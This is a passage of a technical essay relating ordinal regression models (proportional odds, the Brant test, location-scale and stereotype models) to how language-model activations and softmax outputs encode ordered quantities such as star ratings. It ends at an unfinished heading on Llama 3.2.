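With $p$ predictors and $K$ values of S, a model with a separate direction at each threshold has $p(K-1)$ slopes, while proportional odds has $p$. Peterson and Harrell (1990), in *Partial Proportional Odds Models for Ordinal Response Variables*, proposed a compromise that lets the effects of only some predictors vary with the threshold. The log-odds at threshold $t$ are $\beta \cdot x + \gamma_t \cdot z + b_t$, where $x$ holds the predictors with constant effects and $z$ holds the others. The individual coordinates of an activation have no special status, so for a language model it is more natural to separate the two kinds of effect by subspace than by coordinate. The differences between the slope vectors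 lie in some subspace, and moving the activation at right angles to it changes every threshold's log-odds by the same amount.

*Understanding and interpreting generalized ordered logit models* (Williams, 2016) illustrates these models with invented survey data in which a thousand men and a thousand women say how much they agree with a statement. Only the women's answers differ between the two examples below.

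| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Women, example A | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Women, example B | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |

| Contrast | Men's odds | Women's odds, A | Odds ratio, A | Women's odds, B | Odds ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above "strongly disagree" | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Above "disagree" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
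| Above "agree" | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

In example A, being a woman triples the odds of answering above every threshold, as proportional odds requires. In example B, women avoid both extremes, so the odds ratio falls from 3 to 1/3 as the threshold rises. The proportional-odds model fits a slope of exactly zero to these data, which suggests that gender is unrelated to the answers.

In a third example, Williams gives the women's counts as 100, 300, 300 and 300, and the odds ratios are 3, 1.5 and 1.28. The three effects have the same sign but different sizes, which also violates proportional odds. With a single predictor, the slope at each threshold is one number, so slopes can differ only in size or sign.

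With two or more predictors, the slope vector can turn even if no coefficient changes sign. Williams (2019), in *Generalized Ordered Logit Models Part II*, fits a partial proportional-odds model to 2,293 answers about whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her child as a mother who doesn't work. Four predictors, including age and education, have the same slopes throughout. The other two do not:

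| Contrast | Slope for survey year (1989 rather than 1977) | Slope for being male |
|---|---|---|
| Above "strongly disagree" | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| Above "disagree" | 0.53 | −0.69 |
| Above "agree" | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The survey year has about three times the effect of gender at the lowest threshold and less than a third of its effect at the highest, so the slope vector turns by 55 degrees in the plane of these two predictors. Williams calls the differences between thresholds largely a matter of degree, which is fair if we look at one predictor at a time.

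Thresholds share a direction if their slope vectors have the form $w_t = c_t w$, with every $c_t$ positive, but not if the slope vectors aren't parallel. In the first case, only the steepness changes from threshold to threshold. The log-odds can then also be written as $(w \cdot h - \theta_t)/s_t$ with $s_t = 1/c_t$, as if the effect were constant and the noise varied. Williams, in a 2008 lecture, describes the same ambiguity in research on schooling, where family background seems to matter less at each successive stage of education. In one model its effects shrink in proportion, and in another the influence of unmeasured factors grows. The two models are algebraically equivalent, and both have one direction.

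### What the Brant test compares

Brant (1990), in *Assessing proportionality in the proportional odds model for ordinal logistic regression*, starts from the fact that proportional odds implies a series of binary logistic regressions, one at each threshold, with the same slopes. We can therefore fit these regressions separately and test whether the estimated slopes differ by more than chance would explain. The test has to allow for correlation between the estimates, because every regression uses the same observations.

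Stack the differences between the first threshold's estimated slopes and each of the others' into one long vector $D$, and let $V$ be the estimated covariance matrix of $D$. The test statistic is

$$D^\top V^{-1} D,$$

which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution with $p(K-2)$ degrees of freedom if proportional odds is true. In Williams's examples, with one predictor and four categories, there are two degrees of freedom, and a value above 6 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The statistic is 0 for example A and 179.7 for example B.

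The Brant test checks whether the slope vectors are equal, which is a stricter requirement than sharing a direction. Of the $p(K-2)$ constraints it tests, $K-2$ concern the lengths of the vectors and the other $(p-1)(K-2)$ concern their directions, so a significant result doesn't by itself show that the directions differ. In the third example, the Brant statistic is 40.3 even though one direction fits all three thresholds.

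A statistically significant difference between thresholds may also be small. *Body roundness index and self-reported oral health among US adults* reports a similar test for five grades of oral health. The odds ratios at the four thresholds were 1.065, 1.077, 1.078 and 1.099, and the differences between them were statistically significant ($p = 0.011$). With a large enough sample, almost any departure from proportional odds will be statistically significant.

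### Uncertainty that varies with the activation

The founding-year example has a standard model, the location-scale model. It keeps the hidden score and the fixed cutpoints of proportional odds, but the spread of the noise depends on the activation:

$$Z = w \cdot h + s(h)\,\varepsilon, \qquad s(h) > 0.$$

The log-odds of "S > t" are then

$$\ell_t(h) = \frac{w \cdot h - \theta_t}{s(h)}.$$

Christensen derives the general form of this model in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* and traces it to McCullagh's 1980 paper and work by Cox in 1995. The numerator falls as $t$ rises and the denominator doesn't depend on $t$, so the thresholds are coherent at every activation. Walker extends his objection to location-scale models in passing, but this model has only one score and one set of cutpoints, so each draw of the noise gives exactly one value of S.

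These log-odds are not linear in $h$ unless $s$ is constant. Instead of a single slope vector, each threshold has a local readout direction at each activation, namely the direction in which its log-odds rise fastest. By the quotient rule,

$$\nabla \ell_t = \frac{1}{s}\,\big(w - \ell_t \nabla s\big).$$

At a given activation, $\ell_t$ changes with the threshold while $w$ and $\nabla s$ stay fixed, so the local directions differ unless $\nabla s$ is zero or parallel to $w$. If $\nabla s = c\,w$, the local slopes are $(1 - c\,\ell_t)\,w/s$. These lie on one line but differ in length, and their sign reverses at thresholds where $c\,\ell_t > 1$.

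As an example in the plane, let the score be the horizontal coordinate $x$, let the spread be $e^{-y}$, and put the cutpoints at −2, 0 and 2. At the origin the log-odds are 2, 0 and −2, and the local slopes are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2). The first and last slopes are 127 degrees apart. Increasing $y$ narrows the distribution, so S becomes more likely to exceed the lowest cutpoint and less likely to exceed the highest.

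However, none of this is visible at the 50 per cent boundaries. The log-odds are zero exactly where $w \cdot h = \theta_t$, whatever the spread, so the boundaries for different thresholds are parallel. On each boundary the term $\ell_t \nabla s$ vanishes and the local direction is $w$. Someone who looked only at where the most likely answer to "is S greater than t?" changes from no to yes would therefore conclude that all the thresholds share one direction, and would miss the differences in direction that appear in the probabilities elsewhere.

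The model with adjustable gaps that Tutz and Berger fitted is a version with straight log-odds. In the notation used here, its slope vectors are

$$w_t = w + \left(\tfrac{K}{2} - t\right) a.$$

They lie at equal intervals along a straight line, so they all fit in the plane spanned by $w$ and $a$. The local slopes of the location-scale model at a given activation also lie in a plane, spanned by $w$ and $\nabla s$. If varying uncertainty is the only cause of divergence, the directions at any one activation should therefore need two dimensions, however many thresholds there are. The Naples survey roughly fits this pattern. Its slope vectors could have spanned nine dimensions, but fully separate slopes did not fit significantly better than slopes confined to a plane.

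### Different evidence for different ranges

The evidence that someone went to the doctor at all last year may have little to do with the evidence about how many times they went. A mention of a sore throat is mainly evidence about whether they went, while a mention of dialysis establishes that they went and is also strong evidence of how often.

Let $A$ be the probability that S is greater than 0, with log-odds $a \cdot h$ plus a constant. Among the cases where S is greater than 0, let $C_t$ be the probability that S is greater than $t$, with log-odds $c \cdot h$ plus a constant that falls as $t$ rises. Then $P(S > t \mid h) = A\,C_t$ for $t \ge 1$. This is a product of conditional probabilities, like the one in CORN, so it is coherent for any $a$ and $c$. Differentiating the log-odds gives

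$$\nabla \ell_t = \frac{(1 - A)\,a + (1 - C_t)\,c}{1 - A\,C_t}.$$

The readout direction for "S > 0" is $a$. For every higher threshold it is a mixture of $a$ and $c$, which differs from $a$ unless the two are parallel. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular and equal in length, and $A$ is 0.5. At a threshold where $C_t$ is also 0.5, the direction is 45 degrees from $a$. At a very high threshold, where $C_t$ is close to 0, it is 63 degrees from $a$. If S is almost certainly not zero, $A$ is close to 1 and the direction is close to $c$ at every threshold from 1 upwards.

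Williams's slides include an example in which gender has an effect at only one threshold. The women's counts are 100, 400, 250 and 250, and the odds ratios are 3, 1 and 1, so gender affects only whether people strongly disagree. The proportional-odds model spreads this effect over the whole scale, with an odds ratio of 1.28 at each threshold. Williams also cites research on stages of behavioural change, where a programme might get people to think about changing without getting them to act.

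*Testing the parallel regressions assumption* gives an example based on 22,244 Americans who described themselves as lower, working, middle or upper class. The slope for household income, per thousand dollars, is 0.049 for being above lower class and only 0.012 for being upper class. The slope for age rises from −0.002 to 0.024 between the same two thresholds. Income is thus nearly all that matters at the bottom of the scale, while at the top a year of age has about the same effect as two thousand dollars of income. The direction changes between thresholds because the weight of age relative to income changes.

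Such differences don't have to affect every predictor. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a software manual, fits 12 predictors of doctor's visits at two thresholds. Only three, including income, show even weak evidence ($p < 0.1$) of different slopes, so the manual then lets those three slopes vary between thresholds and keeps the other nine the same. If a language model's activations behave like this, the slope vectors will agree in most dimensions and differ in a few.

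For ratings, the context can also give evidence about the cutpoints, such as that a reviewer is strict. If a strict reviewer raises all four cutpoints by the same amount, the odds at every threshold fall by the same factor and the direction is still shared. If a strict reviewer raises only the top cutpoint, making five stars harder to get, "S > 4" has its own readout direction. Williams makes a similar point about surveys, where men and women with the same health may draw the line between "good" and "very good" in different places.

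### Two-peaked beliefs

"The year of Queen Elizabeth's coronation" could mean 1559 or 1953. If the context doesn't settle which queen is meant, the probability distribution may have a narrow peak around each year and almost nothing in between. There seems to be no published analysis of what this implies for threshold directions, but the implications follow from the product formula above.

Let $q$ be the probability that the later queen is meant, and let $a$ be the gradient of its log-odds. For any threshold between the peaks, such as 1700 or 1900, S exceeds the threshold exactly when the later queen is meant, so the probability that it does is $q$ and the readout direction is $a$. All these thresholds therefore share the same direction and intercept.

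For a threshold inside the later peak, S must belong to that peak and also exceed $t$. Let $R_t$ be the probability that S exceeds $t$ given that it belongs to the later peak, and let $c$ be the gradient of the log-odds of $R_t$. The direction is then that of $(1 - q)\,a + (1 - R_t)\,c$. For a threshold inside the earlier peak, let $L_t$ be the probability that S exceeds $t$ given the earlier queen, and let $e$ be the gradient of the log-odds of $L_t$. Applying the same calculation to "S is at most t" gives the direction of $q\,a + L_t\,e$.

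A shared direction would require $a$, $c$ and $e$ to be parallel. This is hard to justify here, because evidence about which queen someone means does not help determine whether Elizabeth II's coronation was in 1952 or 1953.

Proportional odds can still produce two peaks, however. With five values, cutpoints at −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and a score of 0, the model gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.07, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.40. But the cutpoints are the same in every context, and these cutpoints keep the probability of the middle value from ever exceeding 0.05, whatever the activation. So proportional odds can't represent both a context where the probability is split between the extremes and one where it is concentrated on the middle value. A language model that handles years even reasonably well has to represent both.

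Survey data show a similar pattern. *Testing the parallel regressions assumption* sorts 22,818 Americans into liberals, moderates and conservatives. Compared with people who have a high-school education or less, graduates have a slope of −0.60 for being moderate or conservative and 0.20 for being conservative. They are more likely to be liberal, more likely to be conservative and less likely to be moderate. The proportional-odds model has a single slope of −0.26, which misses the higher likelihood of being conservative.

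### When linear probes diverge but local directions agree

Williams warns that slopes that differ across thresholds may only be a sign that the model lacks a variable or a squared term. His example is a British survey in which 2,123 people said whether the government should reduce income differences. The slope for being female went from 0.48 at the lowest threshold to −0.18 at the highest, and the slopes for age and satisfaction with the economy also changed sign. When he added political ideology and perceived place in society, only satisfaction with the economy still violated proportional odds, though this may be partly because missing data reduced the sample.

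Similarly, linear probes for different thresholds can point in different directions even when all the thresholds share one score. This can happen when $\ell_t(h) = g(h) - \theta_t$ and the score $g$ is a curved function of the activation, although every threshold has the same local slope, $\nabla g(h)$, at any given activation.

We can see this exactly when the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Fit a logistic probe for "S > t" with unlimited data. At the optimum, the probe's probabilities have the same covariance with $h$ as the true probabilities $p_t(h)$. A result called Stein's lemma says that for normal $h$, the covariance of $h$ with a smooth function $f(h)$ is $\Sigma$ times the average gradient of $f$. Cancelling $\Sigma$ on both sides, we find that the probe's slope vector is a positive multiple of

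$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_t(1 - p_t)\,\nabla \ell_t\,\big].$$

The weight $p_t(1 - p_t)$ is largest where S has an even chance of exceeding $t$, so a probe for threshold $t$ averages the local slopes mostly over contexts where S is near $t$. If $g(x, y) = x + e^y$, the local slope is $(1, e^y)$. Contexts where S is near a high threshold tend to have larger $y$, so the probes turn towards the $y$-axis as $t$ rises, even though the local slope at any single activation has the same direction for every threshold.

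So a curved score can produce different probe directions even without varying uncertainty, separate evidence or two-peaked beliefs. To tell it apart from those causes, we have to compare the thresholds in the same region of activations.

### How far apart straight readouts can be

The curved log-odds above don't conflict with the crossing proof, which applies only to log-odds that are straight over the whole space. Straight log-odds with different slopes can be coherent on only part of the space. For example, the earlier pair, $x + 1$ and $2x - 1$, can describe two thresholds of one quantity only where $x$ is at most 2.

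Crossings seem to be uncommon within the data. Williams said in his 2008 lecture that tests with tens of thousands of cases typically gave between zero and three negative probabilities. But survey data have few predictors, while an activation has thousands of coordinates along which two readouts could cross.

The general limit is easy to derive. Suppose that the log-odds are straight for all activations with norm at most $r$. Take thresholds $t < t'$ and write $v = w_t - w_{t'}$. Coherence requires

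$$v \cdot h + (b_t - b_{t'}) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } \lVert h \rVert \le r.$$

The smallest possible value of $v \cdot h$ is $-r \lVert v \rVert$, when $h$ has norm $r$ and points directly against $v$. The requirement is therefore equivalent to

$$\lVert w_t - w_{t'} \rVert \le \frac{b_t - b_{t'}}{r}.$$

The distance between the slope vectors is at most the gap between the intercepts divided by the radius $r$. As $r$ grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and we recover the result that the slopes must be equal.

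If $r = 10$ and the intercept gap is 2, the slope vectors can be at most 0.2 apart. If both have length 0.5 and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the distance between them is $2 \times 0.5 \times \sin(\varphi/2)$. So $\sin(\varphi/2)$ is at most 0.2, and $\varphi$ is at most about 23 degrees.

For slopes of equal length $L$, the limit is

$$\sin\frac{\varphi}{2} \le \frac{b_t - b_{t'}}{2rL}.$$

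The product $rL$, which is 5 in this example, is the most that any activation in the region can add to the log-odds. Changing the units of the activation changes $r$ and $L$ in opposite ways, so the limit stays the same. The stronger the readouts are relative to the gap between the thresholds, the closer to parallel they must be.

On a fine scale, the directions for neighbouring thresholds can be almost no different from each other. If the intercepts for "after 1950" and "after 1951" differ by 0.02, the same radius and slope length limit the angle between the directions to about a quarter of a degree. *Ordinal regression modelling between proportional odds and non-proportional odds* uses a penalty to smooth the slopes across categories, which has a similar effect. It does this because the usual way of fitting separate slopes often fails to converge.

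With gaps of 2 and slopes of length 0.5, eight successive turns of 23 degrees are enough to reverse the direction. But the intercepts at the two ends are then 16 apart, so at least one of them is 8 or more in size. Since no activation can change the log-odds by more than 5, the log-odds at that threshold are always at least 3 in size, and its answer is at least 95 per cent certain in every context. Distant thresholds can therefore have any directions only if their answers are rarely both in doubt. If two thresholds have 50 per cent boundaries within half the radius of the centre, their intercepts are at most 5 apart and the angle between their directions is at most 60 degrees.

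A bounded region is realistic for language models because most of them contain normalization layers. A common type divides the activation by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates, which gives it a norm of $\sqrt{d}$ (64 when $d = 4{,}096$), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. These constants stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, which is still bounded. We can apply the limit to the activation before the stretching if we rescale the slope vectors to match. The limit is the same for a sphere as for a solid ball because the worst case lies on the surface. Most models apply such a layer just before the output. Between layers, the running activation often has no fixed norm, but each layer's input is a normalized copy of it.

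The activations of real contexts probably fill only a small part of that sphere. Coherence has to hold only for activations that occur, so the slope vectors can differ by more than the limit along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. A probe's estimate is also least reliable in those dimensions.

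## What a softmax output permits

The limits on how far readouts can diverge apply only when the log-odds are straight. The softmax at a language model's output determines the shape of the log-odds, which are usually curved for threshold contrasts.

Suppose each value of S from 1 to $K$ has exactly one token, as star ratings do when written as digits. We consider only the probabilities of these $K$ tokens relative to one another. The score of the token for $s$ is $h \cdot u_s + b_s$. The standard set-up has no intercepts $b_s$, but we include them because some models have them and the statistical comparisons require them.

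### Adjacent and cumulative log-odds

For two neighbouring values, the softmax denominator cancels, as it did for "king" and "queen":

$$\log \frac{P(S = t+1 \mid h)}{P(S = t \mid h)} = h \cdot (u_{t+1} - u_t) + b_{t+1} - b_t.$$

The adjacent log-odds are exactly linear in $h$, apart from the constant, with the same direction $d_t = u_{t+1} - u_t$ at every activation. The cumulative log-odds require adding up probabilities first:

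$$\ell_t(h) = \log \sum_{s > t} e^{h \cdot u_s + b_s} - \log \sum_{s \le t} e^{h \cdot u_s + b_s}.$$

Each term is a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. The term is nearly straight and close to one token's score where that token dominates the sum, and it bends where the leading token changes.

Statisticians fit models of both kinds to ordered data. Soenning writes in *Ordered regression models* that the two usually fit equally well, so the choice depends on whether the researcher wants effects on single categories or on groups of them. Soenning also notes that adjacent-category models suit studies that sample by outcome, such as medical studies that recruit a set number of patients at each stage of a disease.

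Researchers often balance the data they use for probes. If they keep a share $r_s$ of the contexts with S = s, the adjacent log-odds change only by the constant $\log(r_{t+1}/r_t)$, so their direction stays the same. The cumulative log-odds generally change direction, because the shares multiply the terms inside the sums. Balancing a dataset by rating can therefore rotate a threshold probe even though the language model is the same.

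### The direction of a threshold depends on the activation

To find the direction in which $\ell_t$ rises fastest, differentiate one log-sum-exp over a set $A$ of values:

$$\nabla \log \sum_{s \in A} e^{h \cdot u_s + b_s} = \frac{\sum_{s \in A} e^{h \cdot u_s + b_s}\, u_s}{\sum_{s \in A} e^{h \cdot u_s + b_s}} = \mathbb{E}[u_S \mid S \in A, h].$$

This is the average unembedding vector within $A$, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use this identity for the whole vocabulary. Applying it once above the threshold and once below gives

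$$\nabla \ell_t(h) = \mathbb{E}[u_S \mid S > t, h] - \mathbb{E}[u_S \mid S \le t, h].$$

The readout direction for "S > t" is therefore the mean unembedding vector above $t$ minus the mean at or below $t$. Both means are weighted by the model's output probabilities, so the direction depends on $h$. For "S > 1", the lower mean is just $u_1$. If nearly all the probability above 1 is on 2, the direction is $u_2 - u_1$, and if it is on 5, the direction is $u_5 - u_1$. These directions differ unless $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_5$ lie on a line.

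We can also write the gradient in terms of the adjacent directions:

$$\nabla \ell_t = d_t + \sum_{k > t} P(S > k \mid S > t, h)\, d_k + \sum_{k < t} P(S \le k \mid S \le t, h)\, d_k.$$

The weights have the same form as those in the difference-of-means estimator, but they come from the model's probabilities in one context instead of frequencies across a dataset. When the model assigns nearly all its probability to $S$ being $t$ or $t+1$, the other weights are close to zero and the cumulative direction is close to $d_t$. As the probability spreads to other values, the other adjacent directions contribute more, and the cumulative directions for different thresholds tend to become more alike.

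A single vector can raise the log-odds of exceeding every threshold even if the readout directions differ. Suppose $v \cdot u_s$ increases with $s$ for some vector $v$. Then $v \cdot d_k$ is positive for every $k$, so $v \cdot \nabla \ell_t$ is positive at every threshold and every activation. Adding $v$ to the activation therefore makes higher ratings more likely relative to lower ones. Finding such a steering vector doesn't show that the thresholds share a readout direction.

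### Unembedding vectors on one line

The thresholds do share a direction if the unembedding vectors lie on a line in the order of S. Write $u_s = \varphi_s w$, where the numbers $\varphi_s$ rise with $s$. (Adding the same vector to every $u_s$ would raise every score equally, so the line needn't pass through the origin.) The score of each token is then $\varphi_s\,(w \cdot h) + b_s$. This is the stereotype model, which the statistician J. A. Anderson proposed in 1984. The gradient becomes

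$$\nabla \ell_t = \big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi_S \mid S > t, h] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi_S \mid S \le t, h]\big)\, w.$$

Every $\varphi$ above the threshold is larger than every $\varphi$ at or below it, so the factor in brackets is always positive and the direction is $w$ for every threshold at every activation.

The factor still varies with $h$ and $t$, so this isn't a proportional odds model. For example, suppose there are three values with $\varphi = 0, 1, 2$, the middle token has an intercept of 0.541, and $z = w \cdot h$. The table gives the slopes of the cumulative log-odds with respect to $z$.

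| $z$ | P(S = 1) | P(S = 2) | P(S = 3) | Slope of S > 1 | Slope of S > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.799 | 0.186 | 0.015 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.269 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.186 | 0.799 | 1.81 | 1.07 |

Under proportional odds, the two slopes would be equal everywhere. Here they are equal only at $z = 0$, and in each tail one approaches 2 while the other approaches 1.

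Conversely, with one token per value, the direction can be the same everywhere only if the vectors lie on a line. The proof, worked here, needs only the lowest threshold. Suppose the gradient of $\ell_1$ is always parallel to $w$. Then moving $h$ by any multiple $\lambda$ of a vector $v$ at right angles to $w$ leaves $\ell_1$ unchanged. But

$$e^{\ell_1(h + \lambda v)} = \sum_{s > 1} c_s\, e^{\lambda v \cdot (u_s - u_1)},$$

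where the $c_s$ are positive and don't depend on $\lambda$. If any $v \cdot (u_s - u_1)$ were not zero, the sum would grow without limit as $\lambda$ went to plus or minus infinity. So every $u_s - u_1$ is at right angles to every such $v$, which makes it a multiple of $w$.

### Why one token per value rules out proportional odds

A softmax output cannot satisfy proportional odds for three or more values with one token each, wherever the unembedding vectors lie. We derive this by comparing the probabilities of the two lowest values when $w \cdot h$ is extreme.

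Suppose that $P(S \le t \mid h) = \sigma(\theta_t - w \cdot h)$ for every $h$, with $w$ not zero and $\theta_1 < \theta_2$. Move $h$ along $w$ and write $z = w \cdot h$. For large positive $z$, $\sigma(\theta_t - z)$ is close to $e^{\theta_t - z}$, so

$$P(S = 1) \approx e^{\theta_1} e^{-z}, \qquad P(S = 2) \approx (e^{\theta_2} - e^{\theta_1})\, e^{-z}.$$

As $z$ goes to infinity, $P(S = 1)$ and $P(S = 2)$ shrink at the same rate, and the ratio $P(S = 2)/P(S = 1)$ tends to the positive constant $e^{\theta_2 - \theta_1} - 1$. As $z$ goes to minus infinity, $P(S = 1)$ tends to 1 and $P(S = 2)$ tends to 0, so the logarithm of the ratio goes to minus infinity.

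Under a softmax with one token per value, that logarithm is the adjacent log-odds, which form a straight line in $z$. Exact proportional odds would require this line to level off at one end and go to minus infinity at the other, which is impossible because a straight line that levels off is constant.

The tails also suggest that the softmax form is more natural for many quantities. When the top rating has almost all the probability, proportional odds divides the rest among the lower ratings in fixed proportions. A softmax with the rating tokens in order on a line puts almost all of the rest on the rating just below the top.

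The two forms can be hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. The table's probabilities at $z = 0$ equal those of proportional odds with cutpoints at −1 and 1. If we rescale $z$ so that the slopes also agree there, proportional odds gives 0.023, 0.127 and 0.850 at $z = 2$, compared with 0.015, 0.186 and 0.799 from the softmax.

A similar argument shows that with one token per value, the log-odds of the lowest threshold are exactly linear only if all the values above it have the same unembedding vector. This limits a theorem on steering by Park and colleagues, which relies on what they call a stringent assumption, that a linear probe gives the probability of a concept exactly at every activation. The assumption can't hold for the lowest or highest threshold of a scale on which each value has a distinct vector. But it can hold for a middle threshold. If the values 1 to 4 have scores of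 0, $z$, $2z$ and $3z$, the log-odds of "S > 2" are exactly $2z$.

Proportional odds becomes possible if a value can have several tokens, such as "three", "Three" and "3". For three values, the following scores work:

| Value | Scores of its tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $z + \theta_1$ |
| 2 | $z + \log(e^{\theta_2} - e^{\theta_1})$ |
| 3 | $z + \theta_1$ and $2z$ |

Without the intercepts, the exponents are {0, z}, {z} and {z, 2z}. The exponentials of all five scores add up to $(e^{\theta_1} + e^z)(e^{\theta_2} + e^z)$, and those for the value 1 add up to $e^{\theta_1}(e^{\theta_2} + e^z)$. Dividing gives

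$$P(S \le 1) = \frac{e^{\theta_1}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^z} = \sigma(\theta_1 - z).$$

The same division for the value 3 gives $P(S > 2) = \sigma(z - \theta_2)$, so the output follows the proportional odds model exactly. The extra token for the value 1 keeps the probability of 1 from shrinking faster than the probability of 2.

The method extends to more values, but five values already need 17 tokens with carefully matched intercepts. It's hard to see why ordinary training would produce this arrangement. The proportional-odds networks described earlier avoid the problem by giving the ordered label its own cumulative output layer.

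### Why the tokens can't stay on a line

Without intercepts, if the tokens' unembedding vectors lie on a line, only the two tokens at the ends can be the single most likely prediction. Any token between them has an unembedding vector that is a weighted average of theirs, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed both.

With five evenly spaced tokens, "three stars" never gets more than 20 per cent of the probability, whatever the activation. "Two stars" can reach 26 per cent, but only when "one star" has 46 per cent. So this arrangement, which gives all thresholds one direction, can't represent a confident belief in a middle rating.

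Demeter, Kimmel and Downey prove the general version in *Stolen Probability* (2020). If a token's unembedding vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them), then at every activation some token on the hull has a higher score. In a small language model with 50-dimensional vectors, their approximate test classed 6,155 words as interior. The 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities on the training text had an average peak of only 0.004 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for the top 500 other words. With 200 dimensions, the count of interior words fell to 2,064. The counts are rough because they tuned the test to flag at least 1,000 words.

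Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that either finds an activation giving a token the highest score or proves that none exists. They found no impossible tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In 13 of 143 translation models, they found some, mostly rare fragments of text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and found no impossible tokens in either.

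So in a model that passes this test and has no output intercepts, no three tokens can lie exactly on a line. The test doesn't show how far they bend away from one, but a bound on the activations gives a minimum. For the tokens of three neighbouring values, ignoring intercepts,

$$\log \frac{P(S = 2 \mid h)}{\sqrt{P(S = 1 \mid h)\,P(S = 3 \mid h)}} = h \cdot \Big(u_2 - \frac{u_1 + u_3}{2}\Big).$$

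The vector in brackets measures the bend. If the middle value reaches a share $p$ of the three tokens' probability at some activation with norm at most $r$, this vector's length must be at least $\log[2p/(1-p)]/r$. For $p = 0.9$ and $r = 64$, this is 0.045. Under the same limit on the norm, two tokens must be at least 0.034 apart for one of them to get 90 per cent of their combined probability, so the required bend is not negligible compared with the smallest useful spacing between tokens.

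Intercepts can also make an interior token the top prediction. If three tokens have scores 0, $z + c$ and $2z$ with $c > 0$, the middle one leads whenever $z$ is between $-c$ and $c$. Its probability peaks at $e^c/(2 + e^c)$, which is 0.965 for $c = 4$. Demeter and colleagues correctly argue that intercepts change the bound on an interior token only by a constant factor, but a large factor is enough to make the token the top prediction. The intercepts in the model they checked were small, averaging −0.13 for interior words. Grivas and colleagues point out that an intercept can give a token a bounded region in which it leads, so whether the model can predict that token depends on how large the model's activations can get.

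Two dimensions are enough to avoid interior tokens, however large the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (*Lost in Backpropagation*, 2026) place all the unembedding vectors at different points on a circle. An activation that points in the same direction as a token's vector makes that token the top prediction, and lengthening the activation brings the token's probability as close to 1 as we like. But training may not find such an arrangement. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576-dimensional activations on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. The model learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried.

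For an ordered quantity such as a star rating, a model should also be able to split nearly all its probability between two neighbouring values, such as three and four stars. Two tokens can split the probability this way only if the segment between them is an edge of the convex hull. In two dimensions the hull is a polygon, and each corner has only two neighbours. So for this to be possible for every pair of neighbouring ratings, the tokens must be arranged around the polygon in the order of S.

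In two dimensions, the model can't give high probability to both two and four stars while giving little to three. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that $2k$ dimensions are enough to spread probability evenly over any $k$ tokens. Four dimensions are therefore enough for two tokens. If $u_s = (s, s^2, s^3, s^4)$, the scores can follow any quartic in $s$, up to a constant that the softmax ignores. The quartic $-3(s-2)^2(s-4)^2$ gives two and four stars 49 per cent each and three stars 2 per cent. The two-peaked beliefs about Queen Elizabeth's coronation similarly require more dimensions than uncertainty around a single year.

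### A parabola for five ratings

A parabola gives each rating a region of its own and lets the model express different degrees of certainty. For the ratings $k = 1, \dots, 5$, set

$$u_k = \big(k,\, -\tfrac{1}{2}k^2\big), \qquad h = \frac{(m, 1)}{s^2},$$

where $m$ is the centre of the belief and $s$ is its spread. The score is

$$h \cdot u_k = \frac{mk - \frac{1}{2}k^2}{s^2} = -\frac{(k - m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{m^2}{2s^2}.$$

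The last term is the same for every $k$, so the softmax removes it. The result is a discretized Gaussian, a bell curve sampled at whole numbers. For $m = 3$ and $s = 1$, the five probabilities are 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. Halving $s$ raises the middle probability to 0.787.

Although the tokens lie on a curve, activations with the same certainty (fixed $s$) lie on a straight line, because the second coordinate of $h$ stays at $1/s^2$ and only the first changes with $m$. The score is then $k$ times the first coordinate, minus $k^2/(2s^2)$, which does not depend on $m$. This is a stereotype model, and the fixed second coordinate supplies the intercepts that allow the middle ratings to score highest.

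The adjacent directions are

$$d_k = u_{k+1} - u_k = \big(1,\, -(k + \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

The directions range from $(1, -1.5)$ to $(1, -4.5)$, but the second coordinate is constant when certainty is fixed. The adjacent log-odds, $(m - k - \tfrac{1}{2})/s^2$, then rise with $m$ at the same rate for every $k$, so a researcher who collected only contexts of equal certainty would see one direction with different cut-offs. The different directions show up only when certainty varies, as they did for the location-scale model.

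At $m = 3$ and $s = 1$, the gradient formula gives the following cumulative directions, rescaled so that the first coordinate is 1.

| Threshold | Adjacent direction | Cumulative direction |
|---|---|---|
| S > 1 | (1, −1.5) | (1, −2.23) |
| S > 2 | (1, −2.5) | (1, −2.74) |
| S > 3 | (1, −3.5) | (1, −3.26) |
| S > 4 | (1, −4.5) | (1, −3.77) |

The second coordinates of the cumulative directions cover about half the range of the adjacent ones, because each cumulative direction averages over its neighbours. The cumulative directions also turn as the belief changes. For "S > 1", the direction is close to $(1, -1.5)$ when the belief is split between one star and two, and close to $(1, -3)$ when nearly all of it is on five.

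### Curved beliefs in Llama 3.2

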